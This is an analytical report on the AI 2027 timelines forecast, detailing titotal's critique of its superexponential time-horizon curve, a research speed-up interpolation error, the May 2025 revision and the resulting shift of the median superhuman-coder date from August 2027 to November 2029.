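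The write-up described the curve in words and gave no equation. titotal derived one for the horizon H after t months, starting from H₀:

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α))

With the forecast's values, the exponent is about −6.6 and the bracket is 1 − t/45. The bracket reaches zero at 45 months, which makes H infinite. After that, the bracket is negative and the formula gives complex numbers, which can't be lengths of time.

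| Months from the start | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 44 | 219 hours | 9 million working years |

The program stops once the horizon passes the required level, so it never has to handle an infinite number. titotal accepts that an equation with a singularity can be a reasonable approximation over a short period. But he thinks such an unusual curve needs strong evidence, and he found none.

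### What happens to the starting level

Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes 16.3 doublings. A Reddit user tried replacing the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter and adds another 35.8 doublings. The next table compares the two starting levels, assuming a first doubling time of 4.5 months and no research speed-ups.

| Each doubling shortens by | From 15 minutes | From 15 nanoseconds | Time to infinity |
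|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 73 months | 234 months | Never |
| 5% | 51 months | 84 months | 90 months |
| 10% (the forecast's value) | 37 months | 45 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 30 months | 30 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the far lower start delays a superhuman coder by eight months, compared with more than 13 years under exponential growth. The required time horizon also affects the date much less. Reaching Jurkovic's 240 hours takes 29 months and reaching Lifland's 20,000 hours takes 37, so their eightyfold disagreement changes the date by eight months, compared with 29 months under exponential growth.

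The size of α now matters far more. With a start of 15 minutes, raising α from 5% to 15% brings the date forward by 23 months. The April program fixed α at 10% in every superexponential run, and the write-up includes no reason for this choice. The program varied the first doubling time, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, so the singularity is between 25 and 90 months away in most of these runs.

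### How less than half the runs can set the median

The superexponential runs are a minority, but they have a large effect on the median arrival date. Suppose Lifland's simulation has 100 runs, and all 45 superexponential ones reach a superhuman coder early. The median is the date of the 50th arrival, so only five of the other 55 runs, or 9%, have to arrive by then. With Jurkovic's weights, 40 runs are superexponential, so ten of the other 60 have to arrive. Runs that arrive after the 50th could take 20 years or 200 without changing the median.

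A simplified simulation, which neither side published, shows the effect. It uses Lifland's weights and doubling-time range, fixes the required level at 20,000 hours, and leaves out all other adjustments.

| Starting level | Median if every run is exponential | Median with Lifland's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77 months | 60 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 247 months | 140 months |

By 140 months, nearly all the superexponential runs starting from 15 nanoseconds have finished, but only a tenth of the others have. The median is therefore close to the extreme case described above. The exponential medians are slightly longer than 73 and 234 months because the middle of Lifland's range is 4.7 months per doubling rather than 4.5.

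The full program behaved similarly. titotal reports that when the Reddit user ran it as if the best AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks, the median arrival date for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. Even from that starting level, the program forecast a good chance of a superhuman coder within a few years.

When a critic raised the same test with Lifland, Lifland first replied that medians of 2027 and 2035 are very different results. He then agreed that the program probably behaved wrongly for very low starting levels. He said that he would have expected a much lower chance of fast acceleration if AI had been that weak, and that the program had in effect tied the acceleration to the present horizon, whatever its value.

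### What the May 2025 update changed

Lifland revised the program in May 2025 after discussions with Peter Johnson, a critic who had raised this problem. The revision moved the time-horizon method's median 18 months later, from August 2027 to February 2029. Changes to the superexponential assumption added only about six months. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, added 13 months.

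In the new version, superexponential growth can begin at any of several horizons, and is more likely to have begun at longer ones. A quarter of the runs accelerate from the start. Others grow exponentially first, so the starting level again has some effect on the forecast. For example, if acceleration begins at a horizon of about seven hours, going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes 53 months instead of 37.

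Lifland and Jurkovic's page now includes Lifland's comparison of forecasts with and without each source of acceleration. In that comparison, the built-in superexponential curve matters much more in the time-horizon method than in benchmarks-and-gaps, while research speed-ups matter in both methods. Lifland also warned that users who enter a lower starting horizon should reduce the chance of early acceleration.

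The update also made α uncertain, which delayed the median by only a month. The median could still be sensitive to the choice of 10% as the central value. Spreading α around 10% makes some runs faster and others slower, so the median may barely move, but a different central value would move most of the superexponential runs in the same direction.

titotal welcomed the uncertainty in α but not the delayed start. By his reading of the code, about 90% of runs now become superexponential eventually. He couldn't see why growth should stay exponential for a while and then accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI's help with research. If the main evidence for acceleration was the recent speed-up in METR's trend, he argued, it made little sense for most runs to assume that acceleration hadn't started.

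### Whether a lower start should shift the curve

AI Futures Project gave a fuller reply to the nanosecond test later in 2025. Lifland and his colleagues argue that how easy it is to double the horizon depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. The whole curve would then shift to the right, and its doubling time would still be 4.5 months when the horizon reached 15 minutes.

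Under their rule, starting from 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take 4.5 ÷ 0.9^35.8 months, or about 16 years, and the singularity would be 163 years away. The singularity date on the shifted curve therefore depends on the starting level. The reply works for an imagined world in which AI is less capable but follows the same path. The April program could represent that world only if the user changed both inputs, and nothing in it prompted the user to do so.

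But the rule doesn't help with a mistake in measurement. Suppose METR's tasks were all ten times too easy, and every AI's true horizon was a tenth of the published one. The slope of the trend would be unaffected, so a forecaster would correct the starting level to 1.5 minutes and keep the doubling time at 4.5 months. That correction delays the forecast date by 15 months under exponential growth, but by less than two and a half months on the superexponential curve. The curve really is as insensitive to this sort of error as the Reddit user found, and such an error is much more likely than a 15-nanosecond horizon.

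### Curves that agree about the past and disagree about 2030

METR's results do not clearly support choosing the superexponential curve over one that never reaches infinity. titotal fitted both kinds of curve to the results and found a negligible difference in how well they fit. His superexponential curve had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%. In the alternative, which he called "quadexp", the logarithm of the horizon follows a quadratic, so growth speeds up steadily but the horizon stays finite. Both curves have three adjustable parameters. By 2030, the horizon is infinite on the superexponential curve and a few months on the quadexp curve.

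He then drew six curves, each of which someone could defend with a plausible story about which data to trust. He endorses none of them and doesn't consider them equally likely.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
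| Exponential at the fast pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential trend since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The mid-2026 dates have passed without any robust METR measurement near either threshold. This is evidence against the two fastest curves as drawn, but not against superexponential growth in general, since a smaller α or a longer first doubling time gives a later date.

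The AI Futures Project agreed that many lines fit the data, and said this part of the critique would have fit well on its own blog. It didn't accept that forecasters should therefore do without models, because people who need a date would then have to rely on intuition alone.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's updated results with a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each AI's ability. It compares linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating growth in ability. All four fit equally well, so the additional data has not settled which shape is right. The linear version gives a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for the date when the horizon reaches 125 years, and the quadratic version gives July 2028 to March 2032. These intervals overlap, so the disagreement is milder than in titotal's example,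 but neither version contains a singularity.

The forecast relies on 80% horizons, which are harder to estimate precisely. In the discussion under *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, one participant considered allowing for errors in the human completion times, but warned that the results would depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions because the public data give only one time per task. The participant added that 80% horizons already depended heavily on such assumptions.

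Waiting a year hasn't shown which of the forecast's curves is more accurate, because they are still close together. For February 2026, 11 months after the forecast's starting point, the exponential curve gives an 80% horizon of 82 minutes and the superexponential curve gives 95. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, imply about 70 minutes, a little below both. METR had also changed its set of tasks in the meantime, so the 13-minute difference between the curves is far too small to detect.

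The two curves separate slowly at first. After 24 months they differ by less than a factor of four, while METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13. The curves differ by that much only after about 30 months, in autumn 2027. Measuring several AIs could reveal the difference sooner than measuring one. But the superexponential curve passes Jurkovic's threshold after 29 months, so if he is right about the threshold, decisive evidence might arrive at about the same time as the superhuman coder.

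### The first arguments for acceleration

Since the data fit both shapes, the weight on superexponential growth has to be justified mainly by other arguments. The original forecast gave four, and its authors had doubts about one of them at the time.

Two of the arguments concerned recent history. METR's doubling time had been about 3.5 months since 2024, compared with seven months since 2019. titotal objected that the faster recent pace could equally be a new steady rate or a temporary gain from new training methods, a possibility METR had raised in its paper. AI Futures Project agreed that the speed-up was weak evidence and said it relied more on conceptual arguments.

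The other historical argument was wrong. The write-up said that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, and that allowing for this would make the trend look more superexponential. titotal pointed out that it makes the trend look less superexponential. If GPT-4 was ready seven months before its release and a later model only one month before, they were finished six months further apart than they were released, so progress was slower than it looks from the release dates. Lifland agreed, and the page now describes the argument as mistaken.

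The third argument was that long tasks resemble each other more than short ones do. According to the forecast, going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal checked that this matches the 10% rule, since each step is roughly six doublings and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. But he doubted the claim. He wrote that an amateur with good tutorials can often finish a week-long job, but a year-long one needs real experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

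The fourth argument was that a superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon. The authors put it in a footnote and said they weren't sure it was true, but they made it their main argument in their later reply.

### Whether a superhuman AI has an infinite horizon

AI Futures Project attributes much of the dispute to two meanings of "time horizon". Some people treat a task's length as a measure of its intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps it requires. No AI could then have an infinite horizon, because there will always be harder tasks. AI Futures Project instead defines a task's length as the time that successful people take to do it. Under this definition, an AI has an infinite 80% horizon if its success rate on tasks that people can do never falls below 80%, however long those tasks are. The AI must also be as fast as a typical human engineer and use no more than a proportionate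 share of computing power.

Under this definition, an AI can have an infinite horizon without doing a task that takes a person infinitely long, which answers titotal's objection that it would have to. But being better than people at every task length isn't enough for an infinite horizon, because METR measures each AI's own success rate, not whether it beats a human. People also fail more often on longer tasks. If they succeed on 30% of very long tasks and an AI succeeds on 60%, the AI is far better but still has a finite 80% horizon.

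The authors consider three possibilities for the success rate of an AI with better long-term planning than people. It might stay high or rise with task length, fall but level off above 80%, or eventually drop below 80%. They think the third is the least likely, though not negligible. METR would never report either of the first two using its present method, because its fitted curve falls towards zero on long enough tasks whenever success declines with length at all. For METR to report an infinite horizon, it would need a different curve and the AI would need to be better.

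The authors support their view by imagining human programmers working 100 times as fast. A sped-up programmer could make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary one needs for one. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which exceeds 80% if p is at least 1.6%. With a millionfold speed-up, p need only be about 1.6 in a million for the same result.

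This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmer can recognise a success, and both assumptions are doubtful for long projects. A programmer who lacks a necessary idea may fail all 100 times for the same reason, and if the project is vaguely specified, it may be hard to tell which of the 100 results is a success. The example makes an infinite horizon more plausible for tasks where failure is mostly bad luck and success is easy to check.

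### From an infinite horizon to a date

AI Futures Project argues that a superhuman AI would have an infinite time horizon, and that developers can build one with a finite amount of effective compute. If both claims are right, the horizon must grow superexponentially at some point, because an exponential curve never reaches infinity. METR accepted in January 2026 that this is a good argument, but added that AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to exactly how superexponential the growth will be, and that there is little data on this.

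The argument is also compatible with a late acceleration, in which horizons could double at a steady pace for years and then rise sharply shortly before AI surpasses people. AI 2027 concedes that this is conceivable, but its best guess is that growth would speed up more gradually and that the effect would be noticeable earlier.

The argument also doesn't supply a date. Its premises are that developers will build a superhuman AI and that an exponential trend can't get there, so the trend must bend upwards. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2060 can accept every step and put the bend in the 2050s. To justify an earlier forecast, AI 2027 needs a separate reason to think that doublings are already becoming easier, or will soon start to.

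The case for acceleration is weaker if a superhuman AI's horizon is huge but finite. AI 2027 suggests that an exponential trend might still be too slow to reach, for example, a million years by the time other methods predict superhuman AI. Growing from 15 minutes to a million working years takes 33 doublings. That would take a little over 12 years at 4.5 months per doubling, or about 18 years at METR's long-run rate of 196 days. A forecaster who expects superhuman AI around 2040 therefore has little need to assume acceleration to explain a horizon of that size.

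*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* disputes the argument and shows how much the forecast dates depend on it in the model that AI Futures Project released at the end of 2025. That model describes the same curve by the ratio between successive doublings, which is 1 − α. Changing the ratio from the default 0.92 to 1, which makes growth exponential, moves the forecast for artificial superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to match the AI 2027 story, changing the ratio from 0.85 to 1 moves the forecast from December 2027 to November 2034.

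### Whether long tasks rely on the same few skills

AI 2027 gives a separate reason that develops its claim about long tasks. To complete a long project, a person divides it into parts, attempts each one, and tries again or changes the plan when something fails. Planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes are useful at every level of such a project. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which differs from one task to the next. An AI that becomes better at managing long projects should therefore improve on many of them at once, and going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should need less extra compute than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

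The argument is plausible at these extremes, but it doesn't show where doublings start to get easier or by how much. The best available data on how difficulty changes with task length give the argument little support. In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's results, doublings below 30 minutes were easier than longer ones. But METR has few tasks longer than a working day, and the argument is mainly about tasks of weeks or more.

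The AI 2027 team says its thinking on superexponential growth was underdeveloped in April 2025, and it has since concluded that such growth deserved more than the 45% probability the team had given it. Lifland tested the 10% rule against his intuition by estimating the relative difficulty of doublings at various horizon lengths before checking what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that the rule's curve accelerates too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He expects substantial acceleration to begin at horizons between weeks and months. The team tried other equations but found none that was similarly simple and fitted his estimates better, so it kept the same form in the next model.

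Lifland's revised view of when acceleration begins greatly affects the April forecast's arithmetic. Suppose horizons double every 4.5 months until they reach a given length, after which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Acceleration begins at | Time to 240 hours (Jurkovic) | Time to 20,000 hours (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 29 months | 37 months |
| One working week | 44 months | 60 months |
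| One working month | 45 months | 65 months |
| Never | 45 months | 73 months |

If acceleration starts only once horizons reach a week or a month, it brings Lifland's date forward by 8 to 13 months instead of 36 and hardly changes Jurkovic's. Most of the curve's effect in the April forecast came from acceleration at horizons shorter than a week, where Lifland now thinks the equation is too aggressive.

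## Coding errors in the AI 2027 forecast and what correcting them changed

Besides its superexponential curve, which was a disputed modelling choice, the AI 2027 forecast contained a coding error that overstated how much AI would speed up research in the years before a superhuman coder. Fixing that error alone delays Lifland's median in the time-horizon model by about nine months. Together with the other changes that two critics prompted, the fix moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. A misdrawn graph and a curve fit that the simulation never used also misled readers, but correcting them did not change the forecast dates.

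### How the program lets AI speed up research

The program first calculates how many months it would take to reach a superhuman coder at the 2024 pace of progress. With Lifland's median inputs, an exponential run requires 77 months, including 73 for the time horizon to grow from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours and four to make the AI fast and cheap enough. A superexponential run requires 41 months. The program then calculates how much calendar time this progress would take if AI gives researchers more and more help.

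The amount of help depends on a research speed-up multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. Jurkovic guessed that AI tools were making algorithmic progress 3–30% faster, so the multiplier starts at about 1.1. For when a superhuman coder arrives, Lifland chose a median of 8.5 and Jurkovic chose 5.5. They assumed that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from extra computing power, which AI doesn't speed up.

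Their write-up described this step in words. titotal worked out the equations from the code:

algorithmic speed = m₀ × (m₁ ÷ m₀)^(p ÷ P)

overall speed = (algorithmic speed + 1) ÷ 2

- m₀ is the multiplier at the start, and m₁ is the multiplier when a superhuman coder arrives.
- P is the total progress required, and p is the progress made so far.

The program simulates one day at a time. On the first day the overall speed is (1.1 + 1) ÷ 2, or 1.05, so one calendar day adds 1.05 days of progress. That raises p, which makes the next day's speed slightly higher. The program repeats this until p reaches P, and the number of days counted gives the arrival date.

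According to titotal, Lifland's median in the benchmarks-and-gaps model would be four years later without this step.

### Two ways to get from 1.1 to 8.5

The forecasters had estimates of the multiplier only for the start and the end, so the program had to interpolate, or fill in the values between them. It multiplied the whole multiplier by the same factor for each equal step of progress. Lifland had meant to do this only to the excess over 1, the part that comes from AI. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the two methods give:

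as coded: 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^½ = 3.06

as intended: 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^½ = 1.87

The intended method treats research as a fixed human contribution of 1 plus an AI contribution that grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Lifland chose it because he thought each doubling of the speed-up was about equally hard, so going from 10% to 20% would take about as much progress as going from 100% to 200%.

| Share of required progress made | Multiplier as coded | Multiplier as intended | Overall speed as coded | Overall speed as intended |
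|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 | 2.03 | 1.43 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 | 3.05 | 2.27 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

The two versions agree at both ends, so checking the inputs against the first and last values would not have revealed the mistake.

Solving the equations gives a development time that is 52% as long as it would be without AI help as coded, and 65% as long as intended. AI Futures Project puts the median time needed without AI help in the original time-horizon model at roughly 60 months. AI help reduces that to 31 months in the code as written and 39 months in the intended calculation, a difference of nearly eight months. The full simulation gives a difference of nine months, perhaps partly because the program slows progress from about 2029, when it assumes that companies can no longer increase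 their investment as fast.

Whether this was a bug depends on what Lifland intended, which the published text doesn't make clear. The write-up stated that the rate of progress "goes up exponentially from the starting rate to the ending rate", which matches what the code did.

But other details support Lifland's account. The original code stored each multiplier with 1 already subtracted, which would be an odd choice unless the plan was to interpolate the excess over 1. According to a footnote in the write-up, the random draws for the final multiplier also came from a distribution of that excess. Lifland took responsibility for the error and said it was simple enough that he should have caught it.

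### How running the model backwards exposed the error

In June 2025, titotal ran the forecast's program backwards by giving it a negative time step, a test the forecasters hadn't run before publishing. He argued that the test was fair because nothing special happened in 2025, so an equation that describes how AI speeds up research should also give sensible values for 2022.

With Jurkovic's inputs, the model's research speed around 2022 was about 0.6, which would mean that research had gone more slowly than it would have with no AI at all. In the distant past, the equation makes the algorithmic speed approach zero and the overall speed approach one half, which would mean that researchers made no algorithmic progress before AI tools existed.

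titotal calculated that, according to the model, AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Dividing the present multiplier of 1.1 by 0.6 actually gives 83%, but either figure is far above Jurkovic's own estimate of 3–30%. titotal thought the forecasters had assumed that a starting value of 1.1 would make the model match that estimate, without noticing what the equation implied for earlier years. To get 1.1 in 2025 and 1.0 in 2022 from the same equation, he found, the multiplier for a superhuman coder would have to be only about 1.17.

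He concluded that the equation was bad, not that someone had mistyped it. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led AI 2027, also didn't recognise the bug at first. Their initial reply that month said they hadn't had time to look closely at this part of the critique, but that the effect of AI's help seemed reasonable. They also didn't expect titotal's objections to move their overall median significantly. Lifland later added a note that the objections plausibly would.

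AI Futures Project published its full answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, at the end of 2025. The response confirms that the poor backcast was largely due to the interpolation error.

### What the repaired backcasts show

With the intended formula, the multiplier can never fall below 1. The forecasters then checked whether its past values were realistic. Before looking at the result, they collected guesses from six people about how much each earlier AI had sped up research, assuming GPT-2 had provided no speedup. The six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three junior researchers working with AI Futures Project. Their combined estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a multiplier of 1.09.

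The repaired curve didn't match the guesses exactly, but the authors considered the differences within the uncertainty of the estimates. This is a weak test, because nobody had measured the past speed-ups. It shows only that the formula now agrees with what the forecasters and their colleagues believe about them.

The guesses about how much early AIs sped up research are also too uncertain to support a forecast. AI 2027 tried drawing the curve through its estimates for GPT-3 (1.0008) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.09) and extending it by 60 months. A rough calculation puts the research speed multiplier at about 14 by then. No one could tell from experience whether GPT-3 sped up research by 0.08% or 0.8%, but with the higher figure the same method gives a multiplier of only about 2.

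The fix also changed how well the model's curves matched METR's past time horizons. titotal had found that the exponential curve fitted them moderately well and the superexponential curve fitted them badly. The forecasters repeated his test with Lifland's inputs and reached the same conclusion, although their exponential curve fitted noticeably better than his, which they attributed to a problem in his version. After the fix, the superexponential curve fitted much better, but the exponential curve fitted the earliest AIs much worse.

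A simplified calculation shows why by counting how many times each curve halves the 80% horizon going back six years, from early 2025 to GPT-2's release in early 2019.

| Curve | Halvings as coded | Halvings after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 4.5 months per doubling | 12 | 16 |
| Superexponential, each doubling 10% shorter | 7 | 9 |
| METR's trend since 2019, 7.5 months per doubling | 10 | 10 |

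The error made the modeled past progress too slow, which stretched both curves backwards in time. At a speed of 0.6, a doubling that should take 4.5 months takes 7.5, which matches METR's long-run doubling time. The exponential curve therefore seemed to fit past data better than it should have. Without the error, a curve that doubles every 4.5 months puts GPT-2's horizon far too low, because horizons grew more slowly in those years.

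The superexponential curve allows for slower growth in the past, and after the fix it comes within one halving of METR's trend. The authors write that this good fit is "in significant part due to luck", because they hadn't tested the fit before publication. They add that they would have noticed the bug if they had.

This result weakly supports the superexponential curve that titotal criticised. The two curves differ most for AIs before GPT-3.5, which the authors give little weight because METR measured them on a separate set of very short tasks. The exponential curve also fits badly for a reason that has little to do with its shape. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time shorter than the historical average because they thought growth had recently sped up, so their curve was bound to miss the earlier data.

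### How far the dates moved

Lifland credits Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change in the May 2025 revision, but notes that Johnson doesn't necessarily endorse them. The revision came a month before titotal's critique.

| Change in May 2025 | Effect on time-horizon median | Effect on benchmarks-and-gaps median |
|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns in software research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
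| Chance of superexponential growth rises with the time horizon | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New assumptions about growth in research staff | None | 4 months later |
| New assumptions about growth in computing power | None | 2 months later |
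| Uncertainty about how quickly doublings shorten | 1 month later | 1 month later |

The separate effects don't add up to the overall changes of 18 and 15 months, partly because of random noise in the simulations.

The largest correction was to the same part of the model as the interpolation error. In the April version, a multiplier of 5 meant five times as much algorithmic progress per day, however much research people had already done. In the May version, each equal step of progress required doubling all the research effort accumulated so far. After 100 units of effort, for example, the next step took another 100 and the one after that took 200. AI could still speed up the work, but part of the extra effort went into offsetting the rising difficulty.

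The May revision still contained the interpolation error. These are Lifland's medians for the time-horizon model at each stage:

| Version | Median arrival date |
|---|---|
| April 2025, as published | August 2027 |
| April version with only the interpolation fixed | About May 2028 |
| May 2025 revision | February 2029 |
| All corrections together | November 2029 |

The full set of corrections delays the median by 27 months. The last step in the table is also nine months, which suggests the interpolation fix affected the revised model about as much as the original. AI Futures Project attributes the 27-month delay to the points titotal and Johnson raised, plus a few smaller improvements of its own. It paid both critics for their work.

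About two-thirds of the delay therefore came from the revision that Johnson prompted. Only nine of the 27 months came from code that didn't do what its author intended. Most of the rest came from replacing assumptions that Lifland decided were less realistic, such as the original treatment of diminishing returns.

The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. It stayed fairly high because the fastest runs changed the least. With Lifland's median inputs, the interpolation fix moves the arrival date in a superexponential run from about January to June 2027, which is still before the end of the year. It moves the date in an exponential run by ten months, from August 2028 to June 2029, but both dates are after 2027.

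The forecasters called the overall change substantial but normal for such a young field, and pointed out that a 30% chance is still a serious possibility. Both points are reasonable, but in April a reader could fairly have said that the model put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 50%, and the corrected model no longer supports that.

Lifland's own forecast had never relied entirely on the model. In April 2025 his all-things-considered median was already 2030, because he expected factors missing from the model to cause more delay than acceleration. The forecasters write that, taken together, this judgement has been right so far. The corrected model's median of November 2029 is close to his personal forecast. However, he had adjusted for influences such as geopolitics and the wider economy, which can still cause delays now that the code is fixed. If that adjustment was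 right, applying it to the corrected model should arguably give a date later than 2030.

### Smaller errors in the inputs

A December 2025 note on Lifland and Jurkovic's page corrects Lifland's estimate of how long it would take to make a superhuman coder fast and cheap enough. Lifland had extrapolated how quickly the cost of a task falls and treated a 30-fold drop as nearly enough to provide both the 30-fold speed and the 30-fold number of coders that the definition requires.

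He should have counted the total increase in labour. If one worker who is 30 times as fast is worth 30², or 900, ordinary workers, then 30 times as many workers, all at that speed, provide 27,000 times as much labour. With a target of 27,000, the trends he used give 0.7 and 1.9 years, up from his initial range of 0.35 to 1.5 years.

In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland's median estimate for this step was 6.9 months. A proportional increase would raise it to about 11 months at the 2024 pace. Allowing for AI speeding up the work, that would delay a superhuman coder by two or three months.

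Correcting an inconsistency that titotal noticed would make the forecast earlier. Lifland estimated that learning to handle large codebases would take AI three months, based on a time horizon that doubles every three months at that stage. But in the superexponential runs, the doubling time is three months when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, and it shrinks to little more than one month by the time AI reaches the codebase step. The same reasoning would then give a little over one month for this step. The authors replied that titotal might be right.

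titotal also worried about how the program sets its starting date. As he read the code, it takes the date from the computer's clock, while the starting horizon stays fixed at 15 minutes. Someone who ran it six months after publication would then get a forecast about six months later, even if nothing had changed except the date. This wouldn't affect the published results, which the authors calculated from a start in April 2025, but it could mislead anyone who reran the program to check them.

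### The misdrawn graph

The AI 2027 website illustrated the forecast with a graph of METR's time horizons and a curve rising steeply to a superhuman coder in March 2027. According to the caption, each doubling of the horizon gets 15% easier, but the simulation used 10%.

titotal noticed that the curve didn't follow its caption either. On the graph, the horizon took about a year and a half to go from 8 to 16 seconds, and about a year to go from 16 to 30. That is a reduction of a third, not 15%. When he asked about it, Lifland confirmed that the curve hadn't come from the timelines model and was meant only to give a rough sense of it.

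Well after titotal's critique, the authors found out why the curve had the wrong shape. The code that drew it made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. The difference is enormous. Suppose the logarithm counts doublings from one second, so an 8-second horizon has a logarithm of 3. These are the horizons after each doubling:

| Number of doublings | Doubling the horizon | Doubling its logarithm |
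|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1 | 16 seconds | 64 seconds |
| 2 | 32 seconds | 68 minutes |
| 3 | 64 seconds | 2.3 working years |

A curve based on doublings of the logarithm also depends on the unit of time. In minutes instead of seconds, an 8-second horizon has a negative logarithm, and doubling that logarithm makes the horizon shorter. The formula for the original curve had a second error, but it made little difference because the logarithm doubles only a few times between 8 seconds and a few years.

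The authors compared the published curve with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and found that it lay at the edge of the range. It grew much faster during 2025 than a typical run but was at about the same level at the start of 2027. The curve they had intended to draw also grew faster than a typical run in 2025, but by a smaller margin.

The graph also incorrectly placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. The authors said those two models had time horizons too short to be meaningful, but titotal found this hard to accept because the graph included GPT-3.5 at 8 seconds and GPT-3's horizon was 2 seconds, especially since adding the missing points made the fit look worse.

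None of these mistakes changed the forecast, because the program that calculated the dates didn't use the graph. But they affected how people judged the forecast against new evidence. AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander called the curve "AI 2027's prediction" and wrote that OpenAI's latest models matched it. Kokotajlo made a similar comparison but cautioned that it was far too early to tell. titotal objected that matching the curve didn't test the forecasting model, because that model hadn't produced it.

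In their reply, the authors concede that they should have plotted a real run or labelled the graph more clearly. Lifland had planned to use a real run but ran out of time. The authors also argue that the mistake made them understate their case. A typical run had lower horizons in 2025 than the published curve, so the new models, which were level with the curve, would have been ahead of the run. This is a fair point about the speed of progress, but it replaces the claim of a successful prediction with a claim that the forecast was too low. The authors accept that the new results were minor evidence, and that the results were more informative about the doubling time than about whether growth was superexponential.

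Their later comparison with GPT-5 shows that one new model could do little to settle how fast time horizons were doubling. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, up from 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Counting from the earlier model's release in February, the doubling time is about seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. Counting from 1 April, when the simulation began, they get four months, which matches the faster recent trend. But they appear to have miscounted by a month. The time from 1 April to 7 August is 4.2 months, not 3.2, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months and puts GPT-5 between the two trends.

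### The RE-Bench fit that stayed outside the simulation

The benchmarks-and-gaps model begins with the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a level Lifland and Jurkovic set at 1.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6, close to the median of 0.66 for people given eight hours.

Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the best AI scores so far. They chose the curve's ceiling themselves, drawing it from a bell curve centred on 2.0. Early data give little indication of where a logistic curve will level off. When titotal had the fitting program estimate the ceiling, the result was barely above existing scores, so the projected scores never reached 1.5.

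Lifland and Jurkovic defended choosing a ceiling by judgement. They argued that METR's reference solutions score 1.0, so a fit that levels off well below that must be wrong. That is a good reason to reject titotal's curve as a forecast, though he didn't propose it as one, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is 2.0. Their page gives 1.67 as the average of METR's estimates for the highest achievable scores.

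The forecasters wrote that changing the ceiling made little difference. titotal pointed out that they had tried only values between 1.75 and 2.25, all above 1.5. The forecasters agreed that the sentence was unclear and said it applied within that range, where a change of 0.25 moves the date by about half a year. The next table shows how the wait depends on the ceiling if the score starts at 0.6 and the curve's growth rate stays the same.

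| Ceiling | Time to reach 1.5, compared with a ceiling of 2.0 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 12% shorter |
| 2.0 | Same |
| 1.75 | 25% longer |
| 1.67 | 42% longer |
| 1.55 | Twice as long |
| 1.4 | Never |

None of this affected the final forecast, because the simulation used the forecasters' own date ranges instead.

| Source of the date | 80% range for matching the best humans |
|---|---|
| Logistic fit | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
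| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

titotal originally called this the clearest falsehood in the write-up, because he believed the authors had left their date ranges out of it. He had looked in the summary table. The ranges were in a different table, in the part about RE-Bench, directly below the fit. He corrected his post, apologised and withdrew the word "falsehood". He still maintained that the write-up gave the impression that the fit supplied the dates.

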